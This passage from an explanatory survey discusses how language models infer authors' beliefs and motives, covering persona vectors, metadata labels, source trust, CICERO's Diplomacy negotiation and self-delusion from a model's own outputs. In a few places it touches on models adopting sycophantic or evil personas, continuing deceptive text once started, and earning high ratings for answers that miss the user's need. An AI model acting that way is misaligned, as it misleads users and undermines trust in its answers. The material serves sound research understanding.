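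This was enough for a small network to learn to separate correct from incorrect sequences internally. The network memorized the correct facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but it began to separate the sequences only after about 7,500. It then became less confident in the memorized fact after a false claim. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. The probability it gave to the correct answer in a third sentence was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

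Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this pattern in news articles and found that events labeled as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels concern whether an event happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumors could count as containing two false events. The news data are weaker evidence of how common the mechanism is than the toy experiments are of the mechanism itself.

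Learning to predict text does not give correct statements a general advantage. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave 48.8%, with the small shortfall due to differences in length. Predicting text can help a model reject scattered mistakes, but authors who share a consistent false theory are as easy to imitate as authors who share a true one.

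### Personas early in pretraining

Alpaca had already been trained as an assistant, so experiments on it can't show when the model learned its personas. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, at 17 saved stages of its pretraining. At each stage, they prompted the model to write about a character with a certain trait and about one with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases is a *persona vector*, and adding it to the model's internal activity should make later text show more of the trait. The traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with people even when they are wrong), impoliteness and humor.

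The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different times, with the effect of the evil vector leveling off early and humor barely present by the end. The earliest vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Early vectors still changed the finished chatbot's behavior.

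The results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available stage was 1.4% of the way through pretraining, but most of its vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished chatbot. The OLMo results in particular support the *persona selection model*, a theory that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training brings out one of them. However, they cover only four broad traits, and the researchers did not look for the goals of the people who wrote the training text.

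### Several speakers, or no author at all

The formula for the next word assumes that each document has one author. But a news story may combine writing by a reporter and an editor with quotations from three other people, and a forum thread changes authors every few lines. To predict such text well, a model has to keep track of who is speaking. This resembles the recordings in which a demonstrator's goal changes partway through, except that here the person changes too.

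*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such tracking in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In dialogues, the model had one set of internal representations for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. It used the same two sets whether the speakers were a user and an assistant or two invented people.

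These representations mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers also looked for a representation that stayed active throughout a character's speech. They found a probe that worked on their test dialogues, but it responded to little recognizable emotion in ordinary documents. The model can still recover a character's mood from earlier text, so it may combine evidence about a speaker when needed, without keeping one lasting description of the author.

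A novelist who writes a cruel villain isn't trying to be cruel, so even an accurate prediction of the villain's next line is little evidence of the novelist's aims. The OLMo vectors came from passages about a character named Alex, so they may represent how certain characters behave more than what kind of people write about them.

Some text has no author with a goal. Andreas mentions text written without any intention to communicate and text produced by automated processes. A thermometer's hourly log would be an example of the second kind. The formula still holds if $a$ stands for any source of text, but the posterior for a thermometer contains no information about anyone's motives. Source tags, which name where a document came from, can help distinguish such cases, but most text lacks them or gives only indirect clues.

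### Beliefs and style are not aims

Even if every document had one human author, a model could learn the author's beliefs and style without learning the author's aim. Suppose a satisfied customer and a paid promoter would write the same glowing review. The words are then equally probable under both motives, so reading the review doesn't change how likely each motive is. Pretraining encourages a model to distinguish motives only where they lead to different words. The sentiment neuron tracks whether a review is positive, which helps predict the promoter's next sentence as much as the customer's.

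Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also produce the same text. Someone who writes that a vaccine is dangerous may believe it, or may want to sell an alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann raised a similar problem about inferring rewards and planners from behavior, which reveals only what the two produce together. Andreas acknowledges that learning hidden variables without labels often gives wrong answers, partly because the variables may not be identifiable. As a remedy, he suggests annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals.

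Identity labels can also help. *Personality Latents* (2026) describes a method that learns a short vector from each person's posts. The vector is meant to make an otherwise unchanged language model answer as that person would. As in ΨΦ-learning, everything one individual produced contributes to one description. But a person's posts can have many purposes, so a vector that captures personality may not reveal why the person wrote any one of them.

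### Does the model represent authors at all?

Skeptics doubt that language models learn about authors, because the models receive only text, with no direct evidence of what the writers saw, believed or wanted. The models' fluency might come from surface patterns among words. Andreas gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 continued a story about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died by saying that the mother always made it for them when they were a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write this. Current models make such mistakes much less often, but coherent text alone doesn't show how they avoid them.

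A model can predict text accurately without explicitly representing the author. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that an optimal predictor approximates the outputs of Bayes' rule but need not carry out its steps. In the encyclopedia example, a network could count the statements from each set and learn the probability that goes with each count. It would predict perfectly without a separate variable for the author. A probe would still identify the author type with about 98% accuracy, because the type can usually be inferred from the counts.

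Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to training. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a model on the text of 16 million human chess games. A probe on this model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. But a probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so only the difference is evidence of what the model learned.

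Interventions provide stronger evidence because they test whether the model uses the information. Karvonen subtracted the model's average activity in games by weak players from its average in games by strong ones, then added the difference to the model's activity while it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, one such intervention raised the model's win rate against a basic chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. Random moves resemble weak play, so the unmodified model may have predicted more weak play. In games from the normal starting position, adding such a difference raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9%.

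General damage to the network could have caused the drop, although more than 98% of its moves remained legal. The improvement is much harder to explain by damage, and it suggests that the model estimates the players' skill and uses that estimate to choose moves. But since the players all want to win, this corresponds to estimating their temperature, or how reliably they choose good moves, rather than their goal.

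Researchers have steered other traits too. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the output of selected parts of a model shifted its political leaning in several languages. Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude rate activities as more appealing by adding a representation of bliss, and less appealing by adding one of hostility. In work that Andreas reviews, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. The beaker edit comes closest to changing a belief, because it altered what the text assumed about the world as well as its tone.

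These results count against the view that models track only superficial word patterns. But they don't establish what the representations stand for, because several different changes inside a network can have the same effect on its output. In the encyclopedia, for example, changing a count of A-type statements could steer the network just as well as changing a variable for the author. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this ambiguity, treating personas as latent variables.

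The difference would show in unfamiliar text, such as when an A-type author quotes a statement from B's set in order to reject it. A network that only counted statements would start predicting contradictions, while one that represented the author's beliefs and could recognize a quotation would continue with A-type statements.

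## Source labels, contextual clues and disguised motives

A model can tell authors' aims apart only if the aims correlate with some difference in the data, such as the wording or a label that a developer attaches to the document. Authors who want to hide an aim will try to remove any such difference they control.

### Web addresses as labels

Information about a document that isn't part of its text is called *metadata*. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address in front of each training document. They trained their models to predict only the document, not the address. For the last 10% of training, they left the addresses out so that the finished models would also work on text without them.

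A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. It needed the unlabeled phase to perform well on prompts without addresses. On those prompts, it averaged 56.7 over ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a standard model trained on the same amount of text and 50.3 for a model trained only on labeled documents.

The address also changes whose writing the model imitates. On questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% when the questions followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when they followed that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. In the earlier formula, which averages over kinds of author, the address shifts the posterior before the model reads any of the text.

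The meaning of the address hardly matters during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. Like an identity label, the address helps by showing which documents belong together. It doesn't reveal the writers' aims, which can be opposed even on one website.

### A trade-off in artificial grammars

Training with source labels can also make a model worse at recognizing a source when the labels are missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial text. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a set of rules replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, and the last level's symbols form the text. Each level has two rule sets, and the program picks one at random to use for the whole sequence,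 which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The grammars represent different authors or websites.

The labels name the rule sets. The researchers trained one group of models without labels and others with labels for one, three or all five levels. In the labeled versions, they hid the labels on half the sequences. They then tested all the models on unlabeled text.

Linear probes measured how well each model's internal activity identified the rule sets. After five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five labels were about as accurate as guessing, and clearly less accurate than probes on the model trained without labels. Most of the gap was gone after 50 to 100 tokens.

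The researchers also gave each model the start of a sequence and counted how often it produced a grammatical whole.

| Levels labeled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a similar formula that replaces kinds of author with labels. Labels make it easier to learn how each source writes, because the model doesn't have to infer the source. However, a labeled example doesn't train the model to recognize the source from the text. A long prompt makes recognition easy, so the model benefits from its better descriptions of each source. With a short prompt, it has little basis for choosing among them.

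The benefit is less consistent than the drawback. Labels for all five levels brought no clear gain at any prompt length. Completions that switch between rule sets midway can also pass the grammar test, so the probes are better evidence than the grammar score of whether the model recognizes the source.

It is hard to explain why, with labels hidden, all the models predicted the next token about equally well, even five tokens into a sequence. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better descriptions of the sources make up for weaker recognition, but that doesn't explain why nearly all completions of five-token prompts failed. Small errors may add up, since one wrong symbol can spoil a whole sequence.

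### Does the trade-off appear in real text?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar pattern in models trained on 100 billion tokens from educational web pages. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. This fits the grammar results, although worked examples do more than reveal a source. Adding a final unlabeled phase to the training schedule brought no average improvement. The researchers suggest differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

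If the label comes after the document, the model must predict the source from the text. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested labels both before and after the document. Training with web addresses in either position made it easier for a probe to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. This doesn't contradict the grammar experiment, because the probe used up to 100 tokens of each article, a long prompt by that experiment's standard. The result also concerns the journalists' style, which may reveal little about their aims.

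Labels are most useful when the right answer depends on the source. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether models would change their answers to such questions when the prompt named a different country. Training with labels for each article's web address, country and continent raised the rate of correct switching from 6.04% to 7.78% in a model with one billion parameters and from 21.36% to 24.13% in one with three billion, so model size mattered much more than the labels.

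Developers also use labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on one such model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of training documents. None of these fields records why the author wrote the document.

### Learning which sources to believe

A model may also learn from experience how much to rely on a source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by giving famous people meaningless aliases. One training document might say that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, and others would contain questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the reliable and unreliable tags. The questions and answers always agreed with definitions tagged reliable and always contradicted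 those tagged unreliable.

In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions about them. It later answered questions about these aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The second round contained no evidence about which definitions were correct, so the difference must have come from the tags' earlier record. The effect disappeared when the tags had been right only half the time. When they had been right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true ones with the unreliable tag.

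The effect was small. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this result, which reversed when they combined the two rounds of training. The experiment therefore shows that the model treated the two familiar tags differently, but not that it trusted the reliable one more than an unknown source. The researchers also point out that they used only toy data.

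*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a stronger effect in a simpler test. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, and other training documents showed which outlet was right about 40 of them. For the remaining 20, GPT-3 repeated the more reliable outlet's description 98% of the time if that outlet had always been right, and 92% if it had been right three times out of four. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference about a hidden cause, the source's reliability, which best explains the other documents.

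A later test with real news outlets was much less encouraging. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named outlet had given a different number. In nearly 670,000 trials, how far the models revised their answers was almost unrelated to the outlet's reliability. The outlet's popularity mattered about twice as much, but still little. Larger and newer models did no better, though the newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may differ. One instruction that helped was to rate the source first, which suggests that some models could judge an outlet's reliability but didn't apply that judgment.

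These tests all concern accuracy rather than motive. An author can be honest but wrong, or can be paid and still describe a good product correctly.

### Paid reviews

Suppose companies paid for 20% of the favorable reviews on a shopping site, and satisfied customers wrote the rest. Before anyone reads a review, the odds that it is paid are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the review's text if it is paid, divided by the probability of the same text if it is honest. If paid and honest reviews read alike, that ratio is 1 for every text, and the probability that a review is paid stays at 20%. As with single choices from a mixed population, more data of the same kind doesn't help distinguish paid reviews from honest ones.

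If one phrase is three times as common in paid reviews as in honest ones, the odds that a review with that phrase is paid become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. In a sample of 1,000 favorable reviews, the phrase might appear in 60 of the 200 paid reviews and 80 of the 800 honest ones, so a review containing it is still more likely to be honest. A second phrase with the same ratio would raise the probability to 69% if promoters and customers each used the two phrases independently. If both phrases come from a script that promoters copy, the second may add nothing.

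The calculation also relies on the phrase being three times as common in paid reviews. Unlabeled text can reveal a group of reviews with similar wording, but the reviewers might be promoters or enthusiasts who read the same forum. Estimating that ratio therefore requires examples of reviews that companies are known to have paid for. The initial 20% also has to come from a source other than the text.

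Promoters may adapt to the method, unlike the drivers and mice in earlier examples. Once they learn which phrase gives them away, they can use it at the same rate as customers, which lowers the ratio to 1. If they drop it altogether, the phrase becomes a sign of a real customer, but a detector trained on last year's reviews will still treat it as a sign of a promoter.

Textual evidence of motive is most durable when faking it would defeat the author's purpose. A promoter can mention a product's ugly color to seem balanced, but can't warn readers that the product catches fire without discouraging them from buying it.

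### Inferring intentions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, hiding one's plans is part of normal play. Seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs and then all move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, an agent from Meta that negotiates with people in ordinary language. Its training data included 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games, without labels for what the senders were planning.

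The researchers wanted to label each message with an *intent*, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, in this turn and several later ones, if neither wrote anything more. The moves the players went on to make would be the simplest label, but they don't match the message if the sender was lying or if later messages changed the plan.

They instead trained an *intent model* to predict moves from the board and the conversation. To deal with lies, they trained it only on cases where an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about their moves. To deal with changes of plan, they gave it the conversation only up to the message in question, followed by an invented message in which the two players reached an agreement. On a small test set, the intents matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

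Suppose England promises to support a French army's move into Holland while secretly preparing to attack France. Because the intent model learned from apparently truthful players, it will probably label the message with the promised support. The label helps teach CICERO which words go with which plan, but it describes the plan that the message conveys rather than what England wants.

During a game, a planning program supplies the intents. CICERO bases its messages on the moves it plans to make that turn, which tends to make them honest but can give away an attack. Filters therefore remove some messages that would hurt its position. The program also updates the plan whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, so a statement that was true when CICERO sent it can turn out to be false. To predict other players' moves, the program uses the conversation, including any promises, together with how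 strong each move would be and how likely people are to make it.

CICERO scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one, but these results don't show that it was good at detecting lies. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people and concluded that CICERO won through strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

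Goals are also easier to infer in Diplomacy than in most text. Everyone knows from the rules what the players ultimately want, so only their plans are hidden, and every turn ends with moves that anyone can compare with the players' promises.

### What outside information adds

For most documents, evidence of this kind has to come from separate records. The most direct evidence is *provenance*, meaning where a text came from and under what circumstances. A payment record, for example, can establish whether a company bought a particular review. Even partial information about provenance affects how readers judge a text. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research showing that people find scientific work less credible when they learn it was privately funded. Funding shows that an author had an incentive, but not that the incentive changed what they wrote.

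Outcomes can show whether a claim was true or a promise was kept. They reveal less about motives, because a false claim may be a mistake and a broken promise may result from a change of plan. An outcome helps most when it would be much more common under one motive than another. For example, a reviewer who praised a blender but never bought one is unlikely to be a satisfied customer.

An author's later conduct can reveal a motive that no single document does, provided that identity labels link the author's documents. Suppose a favorable review has a 20% chance of being paid, and the same account then posts nine more reviews, all favorable. If honest reviewers are favorable 70% of the time and paid accounts always are, a paid account is $1/0.7^9$, or about 25, times as likely as an honest one to post those nine reviews. The chance that the account is paid rises to 86%, even if each review reads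 exactly like an honest one. Promoters can respond by using each account only once or by mixing in criticism of other products, but both take extra work.

Outside information helps only if the author can't easily forge it. Gao and colleagues found that placing website addresses in front of test questions raised their model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, even though the addresses didn't have to be real and the model couldn't check them. When a program records where it found a page, the page's author can't simply rewrite that label, but anyone can type an address into a prompt, and that person may also have a motive.

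## When a model takes its own output as evidence of a goal

When a model writes or acts, its output joins the text it learns from and uses to predict the next word. If it treats its own words as if an informed stranger had written them, it can become certain of things for which it has no evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

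### The prize and the frog

In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert would have opened box 2 if the prize had been there.

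Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random and gets box 1. If it then predicts the contents as before, it again assigns probability 1 to a prize, although the true chance is 1/2.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. Treating the action as evidence, or *conditioning* on it, gives

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1$$

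The mistake is in $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert chooses. The model chose by the equivalent of a coin flip, which comes out as box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. The correct calculation treats the action as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that something other than the expert's knowledge set its value:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a=1)) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac12}{\frac12 \times \frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac12$$

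The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but it can't learn from having opened it.

This calculation depends on whether the player's choice affects where the prize is. If a host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the player would be right to be certain that the box held the prize.

### Why failure may not correct the error

Opening the box settles the question, but in longer tasks self-delusion can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

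Suppose the model plays machine 3 at random and wins nothing. If it treats the play as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the play as evidence, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss. This happens because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. In short sample runs, a model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong machine two times out of three, while one that treated them as interventions found the best machine every time.

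In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar five-option problem for 2,000 steps under many settings. The learner that conditioned on its own actions either matched the expert or failed badly, and a slight change in the settings could change the outcome. When it failed, it kept repeating its random first choice, which was right only one time in five.

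Arithmetic explains the sudden change. Suppose the expert picks the right option 90% of the time and the feedback is right 90% of the time. Each choice of an option multiplies its odds against any one alternative by 36, and negative feedback divides them by only 9, so the learner keeps choosing the same option. If the feedback is right 99% of the time, negative feedback divides the odds by 99, and the learner switches to another option.

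Swamy and colleagues connect this to a familiar problem in imitation learning, in which driving systems that receive their own past actions as input repeat them. A car may keep braking because it was braking a moment ago.

### When a model should trust its own words

The same arithmetic applies to text. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a deceptive author and 90% to an honest one, then samples a sentence that a deceptive author is ten times as likely to write as an honest one. The odds of a deceptive author rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%, even though the model has received no outside information.

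Whether this is a mistake depends on what the hidden variable is. If the task is to continue a story with an invented narrator, the update is correct, because there are no facts about the narrator beyond the text. Over many stories, the result is the same as if the model had picked an author at the start of each one and written the whole story as that author, so about 10% of the stories have a deceptive narrator. A model that ignored its own sentences would draw each new one from the full mixture, and its narrators would change character midway.

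In the example of the travelers at the three forks, the clone that remembered its first turn stayed consistent by treating that turn as evidence of which traveler it was copying. But suppose the travelers had chosen their side because they knew which branches were flooded that day. After turning left at random, the clone would predict that the left branches were dry. Its route would still be consistent with one traveler's, but the left branches might be flooded.

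A model can also take its own output as evidence of a fact. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name an author often know who it was, so the model may treat its guess as knowledge and continue as if Maxwell wrote the paper.

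The model's words also can't change what a user wants. Suppose someone asks for an explanation of a contract without saying who it is for, and the model guesses that the reader is a lawyer. After a page of legal terms, the text looks like something a lawyer asked for, even though the user may be a tenant.

The user's reply is real evidence. If $x_1$ is the request, $x_2$ the model's answer and $x_3$ the reply, Ortega and colleagues give the correct posterior as

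$$p(\theta \mid x_1, \mathrm{do}(x_2), x_3) \propto p(\theta)\; p(x_1 \mid \theta)\; p(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The formula leaves out $p(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, the probability that an informed person would have given the model's answer. The answer still appears in the last factor because the meaning of a reply such as "yes, exactly" depends on it.

One conversation can contain both kinds of hidden variable. A model that plays a doctor should keep the doctor's manner from one sentence to the next, but it shouldn't treat a diagnosis it guessed as established. Even a correct update about a character can be unwelcome, because if a chatbot's answer happens to include one deceptive sentence, staying in character means writing more deceptive sentences.

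### Why more recordings don't help

A model can learn to discount its own actions if the expert is available during training. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model acts first and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training scores the model's prediction against the expert's action, but the model's own action goes into the history. The model therefore learns from histories in which the actions contain none of the expert's private information.

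Recordings can't show the model the results of its own actions. If the model opens box 2 but the expert in the recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after opening box 2. Switching to a recording that starts with the expert opening box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 on that occasion. The problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence.

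Swamy and colleagues prove that interactive training is enough when the learner can eventually infer from the history what the expert knew and can recover from its early mistakes. Under these conditions, if a suitable policy exists, a learner that practices in the environment, with or without an expert to consult, can match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode. Offline imitation has no such guarantee. On some problems, a learner whose prediction errors on the expert's recordings shrink to zero still never catches up, because its early mistakes keep hurting its performance.

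Another test used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner either saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, or learned the target only after 200 steps. Giving a behavioral clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on both robots, while the same history helped an interactively trained learner predict the expert's actions. This is a problem for offline imitation, because the history can also give a learner clues to what the expert saw, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains.

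The error matters less when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If the boxes were made of glass, the model would see the prize, and its own choice would not change its estimate of where the prize is. A learner can also avoid the error if it has separate estimates of how experts choose and how the world responds, since it can then avoid counting its own choices as evidence. An ordinary sequence predictor learns only the combination of the two.

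### Using demonstrations only as a starting point

In *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) keep these estimates separate. In one example, a teacher adapts lessons to each student's learning style, which is not recorded. Their method, ExPerior, uses the mixed demonstrations only to estimate how common each hidden situation is. The learner then uses this estimate as its prior for a new student.

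The learner then draws one possible situation from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that situation, and updates its beliefs only on the reward it observes. The demonstrations help by ruling out most strategies in advance. If teachers used only two methods with similar students, the learner can concentrate on those two.

The researchers tested ExPerior on ten slot machines and measured how much reward it lost compared with always playing the best one. When the same machine was usually the best, ExPerior lost 0.7 units on average, about the same as the 0.9 lost by a learner given the true prior. When the best machine varied widely, ExPerior lost 24.5 and the other learner lost 21.5. Demonstrations are therefore least useful when the experts' hidden situations called for very different actions.

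Infinitely many priors can fit the same demonstrations, so the prior can't be identified from them. When the method assumed the correct mathematical form for the prior, its loss in the easiest case was 0.7. With a badly chosen form, the loss rose to 547. A more cautious version, which picks the least informative prior that fits the data, had a loss of 11.6.

The method also needs rewards and a hidden situation that stays the same while the learner infers it. A chatbot could meet both conditions if the user's aim stays fixed during a conversation and the user's reactions show whether an answer helped. Pretraining would supply the prior over what users tend to want, and the user's replies would update it.

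### Retraining a predictor on its own results

Douglas and colleagues study another remedy, letting the predictor act and then training it on what happened. They tested it on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The recorded experts always knew the full code, so a model trained on their games expected the lock to open once the last switches were set, even when it had guessed the settings itself.

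The researchers trained the model further on its own games, with failures marked as failures. This reduced their measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means the model's predictions match the true chance of success. But the model found the right code only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games, up from 16.3%, because knowing that its guesses often fail doesn't reveal the right code.

They also describe a related error about the model's own future behavior, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. To make the model play well, the researchers ask it what a winning player would do.

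Most winners in the data started with a heart, because random players who start with a diamond rarely choose the two more they need to win. The model therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, as if a less competent player were going to take over after the first move. But if it did start with a diamond, it would play two more and win, as the winners who started that way did.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this step by step. The chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, as long as the model initially gives every action some probability.

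The outcomes are essential to this remedy. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into its training data, the model will only confirm its own errors.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers studying language models have mostly measured whether a model's earlier answers influence its later ones more than they should. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding the model's first answer and sometimes including advice supposedly from another model.

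Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the original was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The original answer contained no new information, because the model had produced it from the same question and the same knowledge. It would have been informative if the model had produced it using a document that was no longer available to it. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed a similar bias.

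The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model. That doesn't fit self-delusion, which the effect otherwise looks like, because a model that simply mistook its own output for an informed person's should also have given weight to another model's answer. The result suggests a preference for consistency with itself, which a model could have learned from text in which people stand by what they have said.

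Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's past mistakes affect its later accuracy. Models kept a running total, adding one number from a given list each turn. The researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, then checked whether at turn 100 it correctly added the next number to its previous total. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. One would expect this if the model treats a transcript full of errors as the work of someone who makes errors.

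Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the transcript. However, the models also had no access to their earlier reasoning and didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history helped ordinary models too, so reinforcement learning may not be the full explanation. The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family reliably kept a written counter that only went up by one each turn.

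Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate. This result is harder to interpret because the model had read its opponent's arguments as well as its own.

A model has to recognize its own words before it can discount them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that training after pretraining makes models better at distinguishing text they are producing as the assistant from text they are only reading. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unrelated word into a Claude model's answer and asked about it. The model usually said the word was an accident, but if the researchers had also added the matching concept to its earlier internal activity, it said it had meant the word. Some models can apparently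 check an output against what they were computing beforehand. But recognition alone doesn't prevent the error, since Gemma trusted an answer more when the answer was its own.

### How far reinforcement learning should help

In reinforcement learning, a model acts on histories that contain its own earlier guesses, and its reward depends on what really happens. Trusting a bad guess therefore lowers its reward, whereas pretraining doesn't penalize it. Both theories above predict that this will reduce self-delusion and, under their assumptions, eventually remove it.

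In the most direct measurement, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025, *LLMs are Greedy Agents*) gave models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared repeatedly. Gemma2 2B tended to press the most frequent button regardless of its reward, which the researchers attribute to pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning cut the share of such presses from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the share remained high with many more. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this habit without the training, although it settled too early on whichever button had given the best rewards so far.

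The benefit also depends on which mistakes lower the reward. Failed tests reveal a wrong guess about how a library works, and training can teach the model to reconsider if it has to keep working after the failure. A wrong guess about what the user wanted may not lower the reward. If a training episode ends after one reply and the rater knows no more about the user than the model does, a polished explanation for lawyers can earn a high score even when the user was a tenant.

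## How fine-tuning changes whose goals a model imitates

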